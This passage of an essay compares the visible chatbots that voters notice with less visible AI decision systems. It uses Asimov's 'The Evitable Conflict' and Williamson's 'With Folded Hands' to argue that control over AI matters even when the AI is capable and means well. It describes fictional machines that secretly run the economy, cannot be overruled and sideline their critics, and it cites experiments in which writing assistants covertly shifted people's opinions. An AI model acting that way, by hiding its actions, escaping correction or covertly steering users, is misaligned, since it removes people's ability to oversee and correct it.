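These campaign issues all involve things voters can see, such as a chatbot on a child's phone, a higher bill or an empty desk, rather than a feed that has ranked a friend's posts too low to appear or a screening tool that has marked them as a "fair" match for a job. Pew's respondents likewise thought of chatbots far more often than of search engines or social media. Pricing is a partial exception, since New York's lawmakers have paid attention to it.

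Companies often launch both kinds of AI together. OpenAI announced its 1.2 billion users at the same conference where it introduced a "Decisions API", a service that other companies can connect to their own software. It lets a model called Luna choose from a preset list of options in a fraction of a second, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event. A shop could use it to decide whether to pay a refund, refuse it or pass the request to a person. The launch was public, but a customer whose refund the software refused could not tell that Luna was involved.

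*I, Robot* has a similar contrast. In "Evidence", a whole city argues about whether one politician is a robot. In the next story, computers run the world economy, and only the small Society for Humanity seems to object. Asimov did not present this as distraction, but it is easy to imagine voters in 2026 focusing only on machines that talk and overlooking less visible systems.

Before ChatGPT, it was reasonable to expect that all AI would come to go unnoticed. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), a Pew Research Center report, collected the opinions of 1,896 experts, most of whom expected robotics and AI to spread through much of daily life by 2025. One forecast was that by then AI would be an unnoticed part of ordinary life. The experts were not a random sample, and they split almost evenly on whether the technology would destroy more jobs than it created.

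Gallup's survey of everyday products suggests that the forecast was largely right about the AI people already had in 2014. It was wrong about AI as a whole, because spam filters and route planners gave no reason to expect a machine that people would discuss in everyday conversation.

It may also have been early. OpenAI now describes its most advanced AI as part of everyday life, and in September it launched Dots, which are always-on personal assistants. Someone who has to open a chat window and type a question thinks about the machine at least briefly. An assistant that works all day without waiting for a question could become familiar within months. If so, people who noticed AI when it arrived will stop noticing it at about the time it starts acting for them.

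### The case for perfect machines

Despite these differences, Asimov's stories can be useful in discussions about real AI. Dillon calls science fiction a large collection of thought experiments, and a thought experiment can be useful because it is unrealistic. Dillon and Dihal both want people to take fiction seriously, but Dihal told the University of Cambridge that it was "slightly terrifying" to find Asimov's Laws in a US Navy report, because they are a storytelling device, and there would be no story if they worked perfectly.

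"The Evitable Conflict" leaves out malice, greed and nearly all incompetence. Most complaints about real AI involve at least one of these, so it is hard to tell whether people would still have anything to complain about if the software were better and its owners kinder. In the story they do, because Byerley cannot find out what the Machines are doing or overrule them, and the Machines' critics lose their jobs without learning why. Better engineering would not solve these problems, because the engineering is already as good as it can be.

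Asimov's Machines are a counterexample to the claim that people need not care about control as long as AI is capable and means well. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, even if the example is unlikely. But the story does not show that real AI will behave like the Machines, because Asimov chose the outcome. A different author could have had the Machines explain themselves and retire.

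The experiment also changes more than one thing at a time. The Machines are secretive as well as kind, so the story alone can't show whether the secrecy does all the damage. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" are just as devoted to human welfare, but they take over openly. Their owners lose even more than Byerley does, so openness alone would not have saved him.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more broadly that such stories let the public examine frightening ideas, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and take seriously others that first sounded far-fetched. It also concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI. Stories can draw attention to a fear, but people still need evidence to judge whether it is justified. Experiments have supported the fear that writing assistants can covertly change people's opinions,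 but the experiment with Facebook's feed gave little support to the fear that its ranking was shifting people's politics.

Readers who apply Asimov's stories to real systems have to account for what he left out, starting with incompetence. His Machines make no accidental mistakes, so Calvin is right to look for a purpose whenever a canal falls behind schedule. In Michigan, a crude way of averaging people's pay produced false fraud findings, and anyone looking for a purpose behind them would have missed that cause.
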